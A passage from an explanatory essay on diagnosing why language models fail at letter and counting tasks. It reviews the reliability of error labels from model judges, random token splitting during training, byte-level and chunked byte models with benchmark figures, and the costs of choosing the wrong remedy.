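All this takes work, and many studies use a shortcut. A person or a language model reads each wrong answer and names the cause.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, March 2026) did this for a system that answers questions about long conversations by searching stored notes. It counted an error as a retrieval failure if the search hadn't found enough information, and as a utilization failure if the search had found at least one relevant note but the model still answered wrongly. The study reports that a model judge agreed with human labels on 85% of 200 errors (the counts in its table add up to 176, or 88%). But people had labeled 154 of the 200 as retrieval failures, so a judge that gave every error that label would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The judge identified only 23 of the 39 utilization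 failures and labeled the other 16 as retrieval failures.

The study's main conclusion, that the search matters most, still holds because the researchers also tested changes to the system. Changing the search method moved accuracy by 14 to 23 points, while changing how the system stored its notes moved it by only 3 to 8. The label "retrieval failure" is still too broad to guide a repair, because it includes cases where the notes never contained the answer, which a better search can't fix.

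Beesetty's study tried to measure how often models notice a required part of a problem and then drop or misuse it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each of the 1,546 errors for evidence of this and other kinds of failure, and found more than one kind in about half of them. A program then gave each error the first label that matched. Swapping the order of two labels changed the most common label for eleven of the twelve models. Across all orders, the share of errors labeled "noticed and dropped" ranged from 26% to 76%.

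Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the judge 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was right, but only 50.7% of the time on whether the model had noticed and dropped something. Chance agreement on the second question would be 45.7%. The low agreement was largely due to the judge's instructions. Two people working separately agreed on 83.5% of the clear cases, and the same judge model agreed with one of them on 82.1% once it had the human reviewers' instructions. So the label can be fairly reliable, at least when reviewers have all seen the same definition and example.

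Even a reliable label may not identify the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 left an E out of "DEEPSEEK" but still counted the D's correctly. Had the count been wrong, a reader might well have blamed the missing E. For agents, they propose going back to the moment before the failure, repairing the suspected mistake in the record the model sees, and letting the model continue. They propose comparing the result with two controls, one using the unedited record and the other replacing the mistake with harmless text of the same length. If only the repair helps, the mistake probably contributed to the failure.

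Labels are still useful for deciding which tests to run first. They are a poor basis for an expensive repair.

### Remedies for each cause

| Cause | Remedies to try | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Search, documents in the prompt, or training on the missing facts | The model may have the fact and still misapply it |
| Recall failure | Reasoning, or a question that restores the fact's original context | Some stored facts stay out of reach |
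| Representation limit, tokenizer | Spelling words out, regrouping digits, or training with varied splits or on bytes | Unfamiliar input can do harm, and byte-level models are slower |
| Representation limit, architecture | Reasoning, or code for exact calculations | Long reasoning can lose its place, and the model may not use the tool |
| Representation limit, context length | A shorter input, or reciting the relevant passages first | A passage that the model leaves out is lost |
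| Use failure | Listing the items before answering, or further training | Direct edits to late layers have broken correct answers |
| Incentive error | A penalty for wrong answers, or credit for abstaining | Wrong answers become rarer, but right ones don't become more common |

Reasoning helps with several of these causes, so an evaluator who only wants better answers may as well try it first. But it can use many more tokens. On cipher problems, Hou and colleagues recorded about 15,000 tokens per problem for DeepSeek-R1 and about 800 for DeepSeek-V3, and R1 still got most of the problems wrong. Its answers were very close to the correct text, so most of the wrong ones probably had a few incorrect characters in a long string.

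The remedies that change how the model receives text are the most ambitious, because they mean training the model again, at least in part.

### Random splits during training

A model that always receives "example" as one token gets little information about the letters in it. If the same word sometimes arrives as "exam" and "ple", training encourages the model to learn how the pieces relate. BPE-dropout, a 2020 method, creates this variety by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges. But it can produce tokens that aren't in the finished vocabulary, which makes it hard to use on an existing model.

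*StochasTok* avoids this by tokenizing the text as usual and then splitting some of the tokens. The program picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two shorter ones from the same vocabulary. It normally tries this once for every ten tokens in the text. The rest of the training stays the same.

The researchers pretrained 50-million-parameter models with ordinary tokens, BPE-dropout or StochasTok, then trained all of them on word games. A typical question was which of four words has the most n's. The StochasTok model quickly became almost perfect, the model pretrained on ordinary tokens never came close, and the BPE-dropout model scored in between. Every model received ordinary tokens during the training on games, so the letters were no more visible to the StochasTok model than to the others, and its advantage must have come from what it had learned in pretraining. Its scores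 on standard language tests didn't drop.

The method also repaired models that had already been trained. A model trained for 30,000 steps on ordinary tokens could learn the games almost perfectly after only 2,000 more steps with random splits. Another 2,000 steps with ordinary tokens didn't have this effect, which rules out the extra training as the explanation. The older GPT-2 also improved a great deal after 7,000 steps with random splits.

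In multi-digit addition, a model trained on single characters did well only when the test also split the numbers into single characters. The StochasTok model did well with all four ways of splitting the numbers, including three it hadn't trained on.

This is good evidence that fixed splits keep small models from learning about letters. It is less clear whether large models would gain as much, because the largest model the team pretrained had 275 million parameters, and much larger ones seem to pick up a lot of spelling anyway. All the models were also trained on the games before the test, so the results show how easily a model learns such tasks rather than how well it would do without that training.

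### Models that read bytes

Another remedy is to drop the tokenizer and give the model bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter is one byte, so the model receives "strawberry" as ten separate letters.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and token models of similar design, with up to 3 billion parameters. They then trained both kinds on tasks like those in CUTE, the spelling and letter-editing benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest models.

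| Task | Token model, ordinary words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell the word | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Swap letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The middle column may be the most interesting one. Random strings reach the token model in smaller pieces, and its score on swapping letters rises from 18% to 89.5%. It also swapped whole words correctly 98.8% of the time. So it understood the task and could do it, except when the letters were hidden inside larger tokens. (The random strings may also have been shorter. The one that the researchers print, "bdj", has three letters.)

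A byte model has to process over four times as many units as a token model for the same text, because a token in this study covered 4.56 bytes on average. The byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation.

Comparisons of this kind need care. Researchers usually measure prediction in bits per byte, which is supposed to be fair to every tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't neutral, because

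bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

Task scores are a better guide than bits per byte for comparing models with different tokenizers. An untrained model with a vocabulary of V tokens gives each token about the same probability, so its loss is about log₂ V bits per token. For a byte model, V is 256 and each token is one byte, so the loss is about 8 bits per byte. The token model of Wang and colleagues has a vocabulary of 49,152, so its untrained loss is about 15.6 bits per token, or 3.4 bits per byte. Lower is better, so the token model starts far ahead before either model has learned anything. Among 85 trained models with different tokenizers, bits per byte was also only weakly related to scores on four benchmarks.

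On 21 general language tasks, the 3-billion-parameter byte model averaged 58.6% and the token model 56.8%. Most of this small advantage probably comes from the byte model's extra computation, because token models that ran their layers four times did better on these tasks than the standard byte models. The byte model's advantage on letter-editing tasks is far larger, and the token model's results with random strings suggest that much of it comes from seeing individual letters.

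### Grouping bytes to save time

To get some of the speed back, many byte-level models group bytes into chunks inside the network. A few layers handle single bytes, most layers handle chunks, and a few more turn the result back into bytes. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) compares small models trained with different arrangements of these layers. The table shows the 24-layer models' scores on CUTE after training on letter tasks alone and after training on text in which such tasks made up only 1%.

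| Layers | Practice on letter tasks only | Letter tasks 1% of the text | Training speed | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 on word-sized chunks, alternating with byte layers | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.04 | 0.47 |
| 18 on word-sized chunks, most byte layers near the end | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.04 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary token model | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.21 | 0.52 |

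Speed and memory are relative to the all-byte model. When a finished model produces text, the token model is 3.6 times as fast.

Chunks save a lot of time and memory but bring back part of the problem. In 12-layer models, attention was the critical part. A model with ten of its twelve layers working on chunks scored 0% after training on letter tasks alone. It scored 64% when attention in those ten layers could reach every byte, but only 1.4% when just the small networks between the attention steps worked on bytes. A model apparently must be able to look up single letters in most of its layers to edit a word.

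Some models split text into chunks more flexibly than by cutting at spaces. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict, and H-Net learns the boundaries during training. Neither reliably beats token models at handling letters. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports CUTE scores of 52.3% for BLT and 56.9% for Olmo 3, a token model, both with roughly 7 to 10 billion parameters. Among smaller models, BLT scored 37.6%, the token model OLMo 2 scored 27.5%, and two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2%. The models had different training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of how the text is split.

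*Bolmo* also tests converting a finished token model, Olmo 3, into a byte-level one, which took less than 1% of a normal pretraining budget. The model's CUTE score rose from 56.9% to 78.6%, while its math average fell from 55.3% to 48.9%. But Minixhofer and colleagues had also added practice material for letter tasks to the training text. Edman and Fraser report 72.9% for the equivalent token model, apparently after the same further training. If so, about 16 of the 22 points gained came from the additional training and about 6 from the switch to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues likewise attribute most of the overall drop in performance relative to Olmo 3 to continued training rather than to the conversion.

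Practice seems to matter as much as access to individual letters, because a model can have that access and still edit letters badly. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte-level model, AU-Net, with a token model of 7.5 billion parameters. AU-Net was better at spelling words out (97.3% against 91.5%), but it inserted letters correctly only 7.8% of the time and swapped them correctly only 1.9% of the time. The token model did about as badly on those two tasks (9.6% and 1.6%), and it was better than AU-Net at editing whole words.

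### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes a counting failure for missing knowledge may add web search, which won't reliably fix the problem. It may work for counting the r's in "strawberry", because many pages now give the answer. But a search about the l's in "flugelhorn" returns articles about brass instruments, and the model still has to count the letters.

Adding more training data is a similar mistake when the model has already stored the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so adding missing facts could fix only a few of its errors. Repeating the stored facts in training might make them easier to recall, since models recall popular facts more readily, but letting the model reason takes much less compute than training it again.

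Wrongly blaming the tokenizer can be the most expensive mistake. In the invented example, spelling words out had a net gain of only 8 because it broke many correct answers, while reasoning had a net gain of 73. A developer who looked only at the wrong counts might decide that the model needed to see letters, build a byte-level model, and end up with a slower product that still can't count in one pass. In the Bengali puppies example, the model didn't need changing, because the fault was two words missing from a translation.

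Tools can hide a weakness without removing it. A model that miscounts letters may get a perfect score if it can write a line of Python. That score is the relevant one for a product that always runs code on such questions, but it is misleading if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do alone, or if the model sometimes fails to use the tool. In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT's voice model never called on the stronger model, so testing that model would not have predicted the miscount.
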